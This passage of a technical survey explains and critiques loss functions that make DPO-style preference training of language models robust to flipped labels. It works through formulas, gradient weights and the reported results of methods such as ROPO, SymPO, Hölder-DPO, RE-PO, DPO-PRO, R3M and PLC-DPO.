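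(1 − η)L + η(K − L) = (1 − 2η)L + ηK

When the flip rate η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so the model with the lowest loss on correct labels also has the lowest average loss on noisy ones. The loss does not contain the flip rate, so the developer does not need to know it. The result also holds for models that cannot represent the true preferences. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson proved the result for classification in 2015. Applying the rDPO correction to a symmetric loss only rescales it and subtracts a constant, so the correction does not change which model has the lowest loss.

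This works because a pair's gradient weight depends on the size of its margin and not on whether the model agrees with the label, as differentiating the condition shows: φ′(z) = φ′(−z). In the earlier case, where the model puts the better response ahead by 3 on every pair and 20% of the labels are flipped, the flipped pairs supply 83% of the gradient weight under the ordinary loss. Under a symmetric loss they supply 20%, so the correct labels outweigh them.

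The simplest symmetric loss is the unhinged loss, 1 − z. Its slope is the same at every margin, so it does not limit the influence of a flipped label on a pair the model is confident about. The sigmoid loss, σ(−z), and the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 between margins of −1 and 1 and is flat elsewhere, do limit that influence, but they are not convex. A symmetric loss has equal slopes at −z and z, and the slope of a convex loss never decreases as z grows, so a loss that is both symmetric and convex must be a straight line.

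The proof concerns the average over all possible flips. On a single finite dataset, a model can still lower a symmetric loss by memorising the wrong labels.

### ROPO's loss

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, combine the sigmoid loss with the ordinary one. With ℓ again standing for the ordinary loss, theirs is

ROPO loss = [4α / (1 + α)²] · [ℓ(z) + ασ(−z)]

and its gradient weight is

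[4α / (1 + α)²] · σ(−z) · [1 + ασ(z)]

The factor in front sets the highest weight to 1, and α, which must be at least 1, controls how much of the loss is sigmoid. Liang and colleagues use α = 14 in their main experiments, so the factor is 56/225, or about 0.249. When the margin opposes the label by 4, σ(−z) is 0.982 and σ(z) is 0.018, so the weight is 0.249 × 0.982 × (1 + 14 × 0.018) = 0.31. DPO's weight for the same pair is 0.98. ROPO's weight peaks near a margin of zero and falls as the disagreement grows, but it levels off at 0.249, about a quarter of its maximum, because part of the ordinary loss remains.

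Liang and colleagues prove that the sigmoid term by itself is robust to random label flips. Let p′ be the share of recorded labels that favour the first response and s the model's probability for it. The average sigmoid loss is p′(1 − s) + (1 − p′)s = p′ − (2p′ − 1)s. This is linear in s, so its minimum is at s = 1 if p′ is above one half and at s = 0 if it is below. Random flips never move p′ across one half, so they don't change where the minimum is.

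They also argue that the sigmoid term separates flipped pairs from correct ones earlier in training, which would help the filtering step they add to the loss. With a flip rate of 0.3 and true preferences of 60%, the ordinary loss is sure to be lower on a correct pair than on a flipped one only when the model's probabilities are within 0.04 of their final values. For the sigmoid term, the probabilities need only be within 0.5 of their final values.

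This comparison makes the sigmoid term look better than it is, because the final values differ. In the example, the model settles at 0.54 under the ordinary loss and at 1 under the sigmoid term. A model that starts at 0.5 is therefore 0.04 from one target and 0.5 from the other, and a slight lean in the right direction on both pairs satisfies either condition. Both losses also fall steadily as the margin grows, so for any given model, ranking the pairs by either loss gives the same order of suspicion. Any advantage must come from training with the sigmoid term, which produces a different model.

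### SymPO

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SymPO, which replaces the ordinary loss entirely with a symmetric one, either sigmoid or ramp.

Nishimori and colleagues extend the guarantee to annotators whose error rate depends on whether the better response comes first or second. Swapping the two responses and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged, so the analysis can treat a random half of the pairs as swapped, which averages the two error rates into a single flip rate. This argument appears to require that the original order be unrelated to the responses' content. Suppose one system's answer always comes first and annotators prefer it with probability 0.6. If 40% of the labels that should favour it are flipped and no others are, only 36% of the recorded labels favour the answer that annotators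 usually prefer. Their motivating example is an annotator who prefers GPT-4's answers to an older model's regardless of quality, but that error depends on content, and a model trained with a symmetric loss would learn it. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out errors that depend on the pair.

Their first experiment used pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with the digit as the true reward. They drew 10,000 training labels from the Bradley-Terry model, flipped some of them and trained a small image network for 100 passes. The test score is how often the network picked the larger digit, averaged over five runs:

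| Accuracy (%) | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |

A hundred passes give a network ample time to memorise the labels, and the ordinary loss is weakest when that happens. The labels were also noisy before any were flipped, because neighbouring digits differ in reward by only 1 and about 9% of the labels would have favoured the smaller digit. This may explain why the sigmoid and ramp losses lead even in the first column. The unhinged loss has the same theoretical guarantee as the other two but did much worse, so symmetry alone is not enough.

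The language-model experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, fine-tuned for one pass on 20,000 pairs from either Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH) or UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's scores. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's response was more helpful than a reference response. The ROPO row uses ROPO's loss without its filtering. cDPO and rDPO were given the true flip rate.

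| Win rate (%) | HH, no flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| ROPO loss | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
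| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss beat DPO in every column, but much of its lead was already present without flipped labels. On UltraFeedback it led by 3.0 points without flips and by 5.2 points with 40% of labels flipped. Between those two conditions, it fell by 2.6 points and DPO fell by 4.8. On HH the declines were 3.7 and 4.9 points. The ramp loss fell by 5.8 points on HH, more than DPO did, and the ROPO loss kept a roughly constant lead over DPO on both datasets. The lead without flips could reflect natural noise in the data, or a better fit between these losses and the shared training settings.

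Nishimori and colleagues tested the differences for significance over ten seeds, but the seeds varied only the generated text, not the training run or the choice of flipped labels. The rDPO formula in the paper's appendix also has the wrong sign on its second term, so it adds the loss for the reversed label instead of subtracting it. This makes the formula a rescaled version of label smoothing. If the code follows the printed formula, the experiment did not test rDPO.

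### Hölder-DPO and the redescending property

The influence function is a standard measure in robust statistics of how much harm a bad data point can do. When a small share δ of flipped pairs is mixed into clean data, training learns parameters θ(δ), and the influence function is the derivative of θ(δ) at δ = 0. For a loss with a well-defined minimum, it is proportional to the loss gradient on the flipped pairs, evaluated at the parameters learned from clean data.

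An estimator is redescending if a bad point's influence returns to zero as the point becomes more extreme. A preference pair becomes more extreme as the clean model assigns a higher probability to the recorded label being wrong. If the gradient of the margin stays bounded, the property holds when the gradient weight goes to zero as z goes to minus infinity. DPO's weight goes to 1, cDPO's to 1 − ε, and rDPO's to 1 + ε/(1 − 2ε), so none of them is redescending.

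Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, set out to build a DPO loss that does. They start from the fact that minimising the DPO loss amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the recorded labels and the model's predictions. That divergence contains a logarithm, which grows without limit as the model's probability for a recorded label approaches zero. They replace it with a member of the Hölder family of divergences, the density power divergence, which uses powers instead. With q = σ(z), the result is

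Hölder-DPO loss = −(1 + γ)q^γ + γq^(1+γ)

The gradient weight of Hölder-DPO is γ(1 + γ)q^γ(1 − q)², which goes to zero with q for any positive γ. At the default of γ = 2, the loss is −3q² + 2q³ and the weight is 6q²(1 − q)². The losses at q and 1 − q add up to −1 for every q, so the default Hölder-DPO loss is also symmetric, and it resembles a steeper sigmoid.

For larger γ the symmetry disappears, and labels that agree with the model have more influence than labels that contradict it by the same margin. On film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, Hölder-DPO's average reward was 0.90 at γ = 1, 0.94 at γ = 2 and 0.96 at γ = 6. It beat every other loss that Fujisawa and colleagues tried on those reviews, including rDPO, for which Chowdhury and colleagues had reported 0.99 at the same noise level. Fujisawa and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, nearly twice as long as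 Chowdhury and colleagues, and rDPO, which doesn't limit a label's influence, may have done more damage in that time. On a multilingual dialogue dataset, also with 40% of the labels flipped, the win rate was 63.1% for Hölder-DPO and 58.0% for DPO with an 8-billion-parameter model, and 64.7% and 60.2% with a 12-billion-parameter one.

Fujisawa and colleagues say they prove that no existing alignment method is redescending, but their theorem covers only DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and the reweighting method Dr. DPO. It omits the mixture likelihood, which is redescending under the same condition on the margin's gradient because its weight also goes to zero with q for any positive ε. Christiano and colleagues used a version of the mixture likelihood in 2017. The sigmoid loss, with weight q(1 − q), is redescending as well. ROPO's combined loss is not, because of its floor at 0.249.

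The table compares the gradient weights and the probability a model trained with each loss would converge to in the running example, where the true preference is 0.9 and 20% of the labels are flipped. How the weight changes along a row matters more than the row's overall scale.

| Loss | Weight at margin −4 | At 0 | At 4 | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
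| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Mixture, ε = 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Sigmoid | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 1 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.002 | 1 |

The redescending property guarantees less than the name "provably robust" suggests. The influence function describes the effect of the first few flipped labels, not the effect of flipping 40% of all labels. For heavier noise, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that a correct model gives flipped labels almost no probability. That assumption fits cases where one response is overwhelmingly preferred. But when the true preference is 60–40, a correct model gives the flipped label a probability of 0.4, and Hölder-DPO gives that label a weight of 0.35, close to the maximum of 0.375.

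### What happens to the strength of a preference

The last column of the table shows the main drawback. A 90% preference with 20% of its labels flipped and a 74% preference with no flips produce the same labels for that pair, so the labels cannot show which is true. The mixture likelihood distinguishes them only by assuming a flip rate. The sigmoid loss pushes the predicted preference to certainty in both cases. It would also do so if 70% of people wanted a detailed answer and 30% a short one, even though nobody had made a mistake.

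Training usually stops before the margins get that far. On average, it changes a comparison's margin in proportion to (2p′ − 1)q(1 − q), where q is now the probability for the first response, so at the start the margin for a comparison with p′ = 0.74 moves four times as fast as one with p′ = 0.56. The final margins therefore still reflect some of the difference in strength, by an amount that depends on when training stops.

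Liang and colleagues keep some of the ordinary loss partly because softer preferences could help a model avoid discriminating against minorities. At α = 14 the softening is slight, and with 20% of labels flipped, a 60–40 preference ends up at 81%.

Nishimori and colleagues accept that symmetric losses do not recover the size of rewards, but argue that recovering their order is enough. They prove that if the learned rewards rank all responses correctly, the resulting policy earns a higher true reward on average than the reference model, since training moves probability from lower-ranked responses to higher-ranked ones. Improving on the reference model is a weak guarantee, however. Their ranking theorem also covers the ordinary loss, with clean or noisy labels, because random flips do not change the majority label for any pair. The case for symmetric losses therefore depends on their performance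 with limited data and imperfect models, whereas the policy guarantee assumes unlimited data.

Hölder-DPO loses strength because Fujisawa and colleagues use only the recorded labels to estimate a term in the density power divergence that sums over all possible outcomes. They list this coarse approximation among their limitations. Applying the divergence to both possible labels of each pair would add 2(1 − q)³ to the loss at γ = 2. The minimum would then be at 0.9 on clean labels and 0.74 after the flips, as with the ordinary loss. The weight would still go to zero for extreme outliers.

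### Hard pairs and the start of training

A label can contradict the model because either the label or the model is wrong. If the model is wrong by a margin of 4 on some kind of prompt and all the labels are correct, the ordinary loss gives each label 56 times as much weight as the sigmoid loss does, and more than 500 times as much as Hölder-DPO does. The sigmoid loss and Hölder-DPO therefore give little weight to the pairs from which the model has the most to learn. The mixture likelihood has the same weakness in a milder form. ROPO reduces the problem because a label that strongly contradicts the model still gets about a quarter of the maximum weight, which is enough to correct the model eventually. Liang and colleagues argue that the DPO term ROPO retains is useful when the data are clean.

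At the start of DPO training every margin is zero, so all of these losses give flipped and correct labels the same weight. The first updates follow whichever labels are most common among similar pairs, and the loss then reduces the influence of labels that disagree with what the model has learned. If the model has learned the wrong preference, the correct labels lose influence.

Statisticians know this problem from older redescending losses. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on estimating dose-response curves, notes that such losses can have local minima around clusters of outliers. It therefore starts with a nearly quadratic loss to find the general trend, then gradually reduces the influence of outliers. Preference training could similarly start with DPO and raise α over time, but Liang and colleagues use a fixed α.

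Later work limits influence in other ways. Winsorized DPO, which *PORT* (2026) describes in its survey of robust methods, reweights outlying pairs to limit their effect. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses an adversary who chooses which labels to flip. Flipping a label changes the DPO gradient by the gradient of z, whatever the current loss on the pair, because ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z. The method ranks pairs by how far a flip could move the gradient and removes the top K before training, so it doesn't depend on the model's early predictions. The developer has to supply a limit on the number of flips instead of a flip rate, and the method also discards correctly labeled pairs with a large potential effect.

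## Weighting each pair by the estimated reliability of its label

The losses in the previous section use a fixed formula to discount a label more heavily as the model's disagreement with it grows. Other methods use the disagreement to estimate how likely the label is to be correct, and then use that estimate in training.

The estimate comes from Bayes' rule. Let q = σ(z) again be the probability the model gives to the recorded label, and ε the assumed flip rate. The posterior probability that the label is correct is

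w = (1 − ε)q / [(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)]

At ε = 0.2, a label to which the model gives probability q = 0.1 is correct with probability w = 0.08/0.26 = 0.31, and one to which it gives 0.9 is correct with probability 0.72/0.74 = 0.97. At q = 0.5 the model gives both responses equal probability, so w is 1 − ε = 0.8. The formula can also be written as w = σ(z + log((1 − ε)/ε)), so the flip rate adds a constant to z, which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2. A label is more likely wrong than right only when q is below ε.

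A label is "correct" here if no flip occurred, even if it favours the worse response. If annotators split 60–40 on a pair and the model predicts that split, a label for the less popular response has q = 0.4 and w = 0.73. A minority label on a closely divided pair therefore keeps most of its weight.

### Alternating between posteriors and training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, build a training method on this posterior. They use expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. The hidden part here is whether each label is correct. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

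1. Compute w for every pair from the current model and flip rate.
2. Train the model on soft labels by minimising wℓ(z) + (1 − w)ℓ(−z), and set ε to the average of 1 − w.

In the running example, flips reduce the first response's share of the labels from 0.90 to 0.74. Suppose the model gives the first response a probability of 0.9 and ε is 0.2. Labels for the first response then get w = 0.973, and labels for the second get w = 0.308. The average w is 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.80, so ε stays at 0.2. The average soft target for the first response is 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.692 = 0.90, so the model's probability also stays at 0.9.

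In practice, RE-PO recomputes w at every training step instead of training to convergence in between. With w held constant during the step, the gradient weight is

w(1 − q) − (1 − w)q = w − q

Substituting the formula for w gives (1 − 2ε)q(1 − q) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)q], which is the gradient weight of the mixture likelihood. With a fixed flip rate, the two methods therefore make identical updates. But RE-PO learns ε, moving it a tenth of the way towards each batch's average of 1 − w. It can also learn a separate rate for each annotator, as described in the next section. RE-PO adds very little computation, because DPO already computes every margin that the formulas need.

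When ε is below one half, w is larger than q, so by the formula w − q each update pushes the pair towards its recorded label, though only very weakly when w is near zero. If the model ends up with the opposite preference, it learned that from other pairs. This contradicts a common description of such methods, including that of Cao and colleagues, who write that when w approaches zero, the loss reverses direction and pushes towards the true preference.

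RE-PO also works with other preference losses. It defines the model's probability for a label as σ(loss for the reversed label − loss for the recorded label). For DPO, this difference is z. For IPO, which uses a squared loss, the difference is proportional to z, so the "robust IPO" is a rescaled DPO loss with soft labels and no longer has IPO's finite best margin. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective can differ from the original for losses of this kind. A gain over IPO could therefore come from the change of loss as well as from the reliability weighting.

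### What RE-PO achieved

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on responses to UltraFeedback prompts, without adding noise. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each response with a reference response, and corrected for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

| Win rate, corrected for length (%) | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
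|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 40.8 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7 | 41.3 |
| rDPO | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1 | 39.3 |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5 | 44.1 |

RE-PO also improved on the standard version of all three other losses tested, with both models. The datasets did not identify annotators, so these runs used one shared flip rate. The last row is therefore a test of the mixture likelihood with a learned ε, which is valuable because comparisons of robust losses usually omit the mixture.

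The seven-point gain on Mistral depends on the settings, however. It came from a starting flip rate of 0.1 and an update speed of 0.1, while seven other settings gave gains of 1.6 to 4.9 points on the same benchmark. With the two slowest update speeds, the win rate without the length correction fell slightly below DPO's. Those runs keep ε near its starting value for longer, so they are the closest to a plain mixture likelihood. Their results suggest that much of the benefit came from adjusting ε.

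Some of the labels that RE-PO rated as unreliable were plainly poor. One prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 to classify a text. The response labeled as preferred gave the right number, then added a long series of invented questions and answers, several of them wrong. The rejected response gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated the probability that this label was correct at 0.037.

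Cao and colleagues also prove that the estimated flip rate converges to the actual one, but the proof assumes that the model already matches the true preferences, which is hard to achieve. If the model has memorised its labels, q and therefore w are near 1 on every pair, ε shrinks towards zero, and RE-PO reduces to ordinary DPO. However, in a test that used a 0.5-billion-parameter model and treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth, the estimates closely tracked the injected noise.

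### Best and worst cases over nearby distributions

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a general method for training on data that may differ from the target distribution. It minimises the highest average loss over all distributions within a set distance of the dataset, rather than the average loss on the dataset itself. How DRO treats a doubtful label depends on the ways in which these distributions are allowed to differ from the dataset.

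In Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, the distributions range over whole preference pairs. An alternative distribution can count some pairs more and others less, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence limits how far it departs from equal weights. The resulting loss is

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log(average of q^(1/β′))

where β′ controls the strength of the reweighting. In the gradient, each pair's ordinary weight of 1 − q is multiplied by a factor proportional to q^(1/β′). At β′ = 1, a pair with q = 0.9 gets a factor nine times as large as a pair with q = 0.1. A very large β′ gives back DPO.

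These factors give more weight to labels that the model rates as likely. Wu and colleagues describe the method as optimising against worst-case scenarios, but their formula takes the maximum of the log-likelihood, not of the loss, so it selects the nearby distribution under which the recorded labels are most plausible. A true worst case would put the most weight on the pairs with the highest loss, where flipped labels are concentrated. Using the best case makes more sense when labels may be wrong, but it does not come with the usual DRO guarantee.

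Dr. DPO is also closer to the symmetric losses than its derivation suggests. At β′ = 1, minimising −log(average q) over the whole dataset is the same as minimising the average sigmoid loss, which is symmetric. The weight of a label goes to zero as the model contradicts it more strongly. This appears to meet the redescending condition, although Fujisawa and colleagues' theorem lists Dr. DPO among the losses that fail it.

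The change takes one line of code and adds almost no computation, but small batches weaken the method because the average runs over the current batch. With one pair in the batch, the logarithm and the power cancel, and the loss is exactly the DPO loss.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the prompts and responses as they are and take the worst case only over the label. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from a soft label s, such as the share of judges who chose the first response. The probability p of that label can move away from s as long as

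(p − s)² ≤ ρs(1 − s)

where ρ sets the size of the allowed error. The loss is pℓ(z) + (1 − p)ℓ(−z), with z here measured for the first response. Because it is linear in p, the worst case is always at an end of the range. If the model favours the first response, p becomes s − √(ρs(1 − s)), and if it favours the second, p becomes s + √(ρs(1 − s)), with both kept between 0 and 1.

The adjustment always lowers the target for the response the model currently favours. At ρ = 0.1, a vote of nine to one for that response becomes a target of 0.81, and a vote of seven to three becomes 0.56. With a vote of six to four, the target for the majority's choice is 0.45 when the model favours that choice and 0.75 when it favours the other response, so training pulls the margin back to zero from either side. The same happens with any vote closer than about 65–35, leaving the model with no preference between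 the two responses.

With a single yes-or-no label, s is 0 or 1, the allowed error is zero, and DPO-PRO is the same as plain DPO. For the method to have an effect, developers need to smooth such labels first or collect several judgements per pair. The training step requires almost no extra computation.

### The price of robustness

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on a public-health task from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can make only a limited number of personal calls each week. The language model reads an instruction such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries" and writes a scoring formula that decides who gets the calls. The training data had 9,500 pairs of formulas for 190 instructions. For each pair, they asked GPT-4o-mini ten times which formula led to better outcomes, and used the share of votes as the soft label.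 They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with ρ = 0.1 and had GPT-4o-mini compare its formulas with those in the training data.

| Win rate (%) | No added noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| DPO-PRO | 35.3 | 63.9 |

Kim and colleagues' 30% condition, which they call low noise, replaces each soft label s with 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s), so a unanimous vote becomes 0.7. DPO-PRO scored 19.7 points below ordinary DPO without noise and 18.9 points above it with noise. On these figures, a developer who doesn't know which condition applies should choose DPO-PRO only if the probability of noise is above about 51%.

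The size of the differences is doubtful, though. DPO-PRO scored 28.6 points higher with noise than without, and Dr. DPO scored 14.8 points higher. Robustness can explain why a method's score falls less under noise, but not why it rises this much. Variation between runs or a small test set may account for part of the result.

Their other experiment, with the small model Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, shows a lower price and a smaller benefit. A reward model decided whether each response beat the dataset's preferred response:

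| Win rate (%) | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

At 30% noise, both baselines beat DPO-PRO on this measure, although Kim and colleagues write that it beats them at every noise level. At 60% noise, most of the labels are wrong, so a method does well by learning little from them, which favours the largest ρ. The batch size of two also puts Dr. DPO at a disadvantage.

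### Flips as rare outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every pair its own correction δ. Their method, R3M, treats the recorded label as a comparison with margin z + δ and minimises

ℓ(z + δ) + λ|δ|

A large δ explains away a label that contradicts the rewards, and the penalty λ, between 0 and 1, keeps most corrections at zero. The best δ for a given margin has a closed form:

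δ = max(log((1 − λ)/λ) − z, 0)

When δ is positive, z + δ equals log((1 − λ)/λ), so the gradient weight is exactly λ. When δ is zero, the gradient weight is the usual 1 − q. R3M therefore amounts to DPO with the gradient weight capped at λ, and it doesn't require storing corrections or making extra passes through the model.

In the earlier case, where the model scores the better response 3 higher on every pair and 20% of the labels are wrong, a cap of λ = 0.2 cuts the wrong labels' share of the gradient weight from 83% to 51%. The cap also exaggerates preferences. In the running example, the learned probability at λ = 0.2 settles at 0.93, above the true 0.90. Without flipped labels, it would settle at 0.98.

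Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can recover the rewards as accurately as if there were no outliers, provided that the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. This condition rules out a constant flip rate of 20%. The theorem also sets a high penalty, λ = 1 in the notation above. Because the slope of ℓ never exceeds 1, a positive δ always adds more to the penalty than it removes from the loss, so every correction is zero. R3M then reduces to the ordinary loss, and the theorem shows no advantage for it.

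The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. On three simulated robots, with three kinds of label noise at three rates each, R3M beat the ordinary loss in all but one of the 27 combinations. One kind of noise imitated short-sighted annotators, who give too much weight to the end of a clip. With Llama-2-7B and no added noise, R3M raised DPO's win rate over the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% on Anthropic's dialogues and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries of Reddit posts, as judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. Each win rate was measured on 800 prompts, so sampling error alone is about 1.7 points. The two gains are suggestive, and more convincing together than either is alone.

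R3M gave a positive correction to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that the summary labels are noisier. But the share depends on λ, so it isn't an estimate of the flip rate. Claude 3 did agree less often with the labels of the pairs that R3M corrected.

### Keeping, reversing or neutralising a label

A two-way choice between correct and flipped has no place for a pair of equally good responses. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add a third possibility, that the pair has no direction. PLC-DPO first standardises each margin by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. From the standardised margin m it computes three scores:

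- keep: log a₁ + m/τ₁
- reverse: log a₂ − m/τ₁
- tie: log a₃ − |m|/τ₂

The constants a₁, a₂ and a₃ express initial beliefs, and τ₁ and τ₂ control how fast the scores change. A softmax turns the scores into three weights that add up to 1, and the corrected loss is

w_keep ℓ(z) + w_reverse ℓ(−z) + w_tie log(1 + e^|z|)

The tie term is the ordinary loss for whichever response the model currently disfavours, so it pushes the margin towards zero. PLC-DPO then blends the corrected loss with plain DPO, giving the corrected loss a share c. This share is zero during warm-up and afterwards grows with the largest of the three weights. Cho and colleagues say the weights guide training and are not calibrated probabilities.

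Unlike RE-PO, PLC-DPO can train the model against a pair's recorded label. When the model disagrees with a label, the gradient weight is 1 − q − c·w_reverse, which is negative if c·w_reverse exceeds 1 − q. The product must exceed 0.7 at q = 0.3 and 0.99 at q = 0.01. The second threshold is impossible to reach if c is capped at 0.95, the highest limit Cho and colleagues tried. The method can therefore reverse the update for mild disagreements, but it mostly cancels the update for extreme ones.

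Standardising the margins may also lead PLC-DPO to treat a label as flipped even though the model ranks the two responses as the label does. Once most margins are positive, a pair with a small positive margin falls below the mean and gets a negative m.

The method reuses the log-probabilities that DPO computes, and a 110-step run took 377 seconds, compared with 378 for DPO. Cho and colleagues compared it with other robust methods on 57 combinations of training set, model and benchmark, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used a reward model to measure each method's win rate against DPO trained on the same data, so 50% means no difference.

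| Mean win rate against DPO (%) | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 |
| "rDPO" | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 |

PLC-DPO has the best average, but its lead comes from two of the four datasets. It is level with DPO on Nectar and ORPO-mix, which Cho and colleagues describe as comparatively clean. The second row is ambiguous because the paper they cite for that baseline is about a length penalty for DPO, not Chowdhury and colleagues' loss.

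In Cho and colleagues' tests, RE-PO's average is just below parity, whereas Cao and colleagues reported steady gains. The two studies used different starting models, data and judges, and Cho and colleagues used the same recipe for every dataset. RE-PO's results varied a lot with its settings, so both findings could be right, but a developer shouldn't count on a gain without tuning.

Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Nectar and ORPO-mix with some of the labels flipped, and measured each method's win rate against DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO's win rate rose to 72.3% on Nectar and 69.5% on ORPO-mix, compared with 69.3% and 68.7% for ROPO and 55.1% and 49.8% for RE-PO. With 20% flipped, ROPO equalled PLC-DPO on one dataset and beat it on the other. On clean UltraFeedback, over three training seeds, PLC-DPO and ROPO were within about a point of each other on two of three benchmarks.

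The tie option matters most when there are many ties. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO had a win rate of 68.5% against DPO, while RE-PO had a win rate of 51.6% against DPO. On ordinary data with Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the tie option lowered the average win rate only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the reverse option lowered it to 51.6%.

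### Learning the weights

The methods so far use a fixed formula to turn a margin into a weight. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, learn the formula instead. They start from the observation that weighting the labels of a pair shifts its best margin by the log of the ratio of the weights. In the running example, flips reduce the margin from 2.20 to 1.05. To restore the missing 1.15, each label for the first response must count 3.16 times as much as each label for the second.

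Since the true margin is unknown, a small neural network computes the weights from the difference and the sum of the two responses' rewards under the current model. Training has two levels. The inner level trains the language model on the weighted DPO loss, and the outer level trains the small network so that the resulting language model does better on a separate objective.

Earlier methods of this type used a small set of trusted labels for the outer level. Qu and colleagues instead use a consistency test that needs no labels. They translate each prompt from English to Chinese and back, and the outer objective rewards a language model for still preferring the same one of the two responses. They prove that the two-level scheme recovers the correct margins, but the proof uses true preferences at the outer level, so it doesn't cover the consistency test.

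This method uses the most computation of any in this section. The outer level needs its own passes through the language model, and updating the small network requires evaluating the training loss at two slightly shifted sets of parameters. Qu and colleagues keep the computation manageable by training only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. They report improvements over several DPO variants on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, with larger gains at medium and high rates of random label flips than at low rates.

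*PORT* weights individual tokens because a rejected response can contain correct passages and a preferred one can contain errors. It ranks all tokens in a batch by log-probability, then compares the ranks of the two responses' tokens at each position. The weight is an exponential function of the difference in rank. This requires no extra backward pass, but tokens at the same position in two responses may have little to do with each other.

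### When the model confirms its own mistakes

RE-PO, Dr. DPO and PLC-DPO all use the model being trained to estimate how reliable its training labels are. If the model learns a wrong preference early, it will give low weight to the correct labels that could correct the error.

Suppose that for some kind of prompt one response is clearly better, 80% of the labels are correct, and the model gives the correct labels a probability of only 0.1. Under the ordinary loss, the correct labels push the model with weight 0.9 and the wrong ones with weight 0.1, so the net push in the right direction is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.70. With RE-PO at ε = 0.2, it is 0.15. If the model gives the correct labels a probability of 0.01, the net push is 0.79 under the ordinary loss and 0.02 with RE-PO, so RE-PO corrects the model about 37 times more slowly.

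A learned flip rate makes this worse. In the first case, the average posterior on these prompts is 0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.44, so RE-PO estimates that 56% of the labels are wrong, when 20% actually are. That raises the shared ε and lowers the weight of every other contradicted label. If ε rose above one half, w would fall below q and each label would push the model in the wrong direction.

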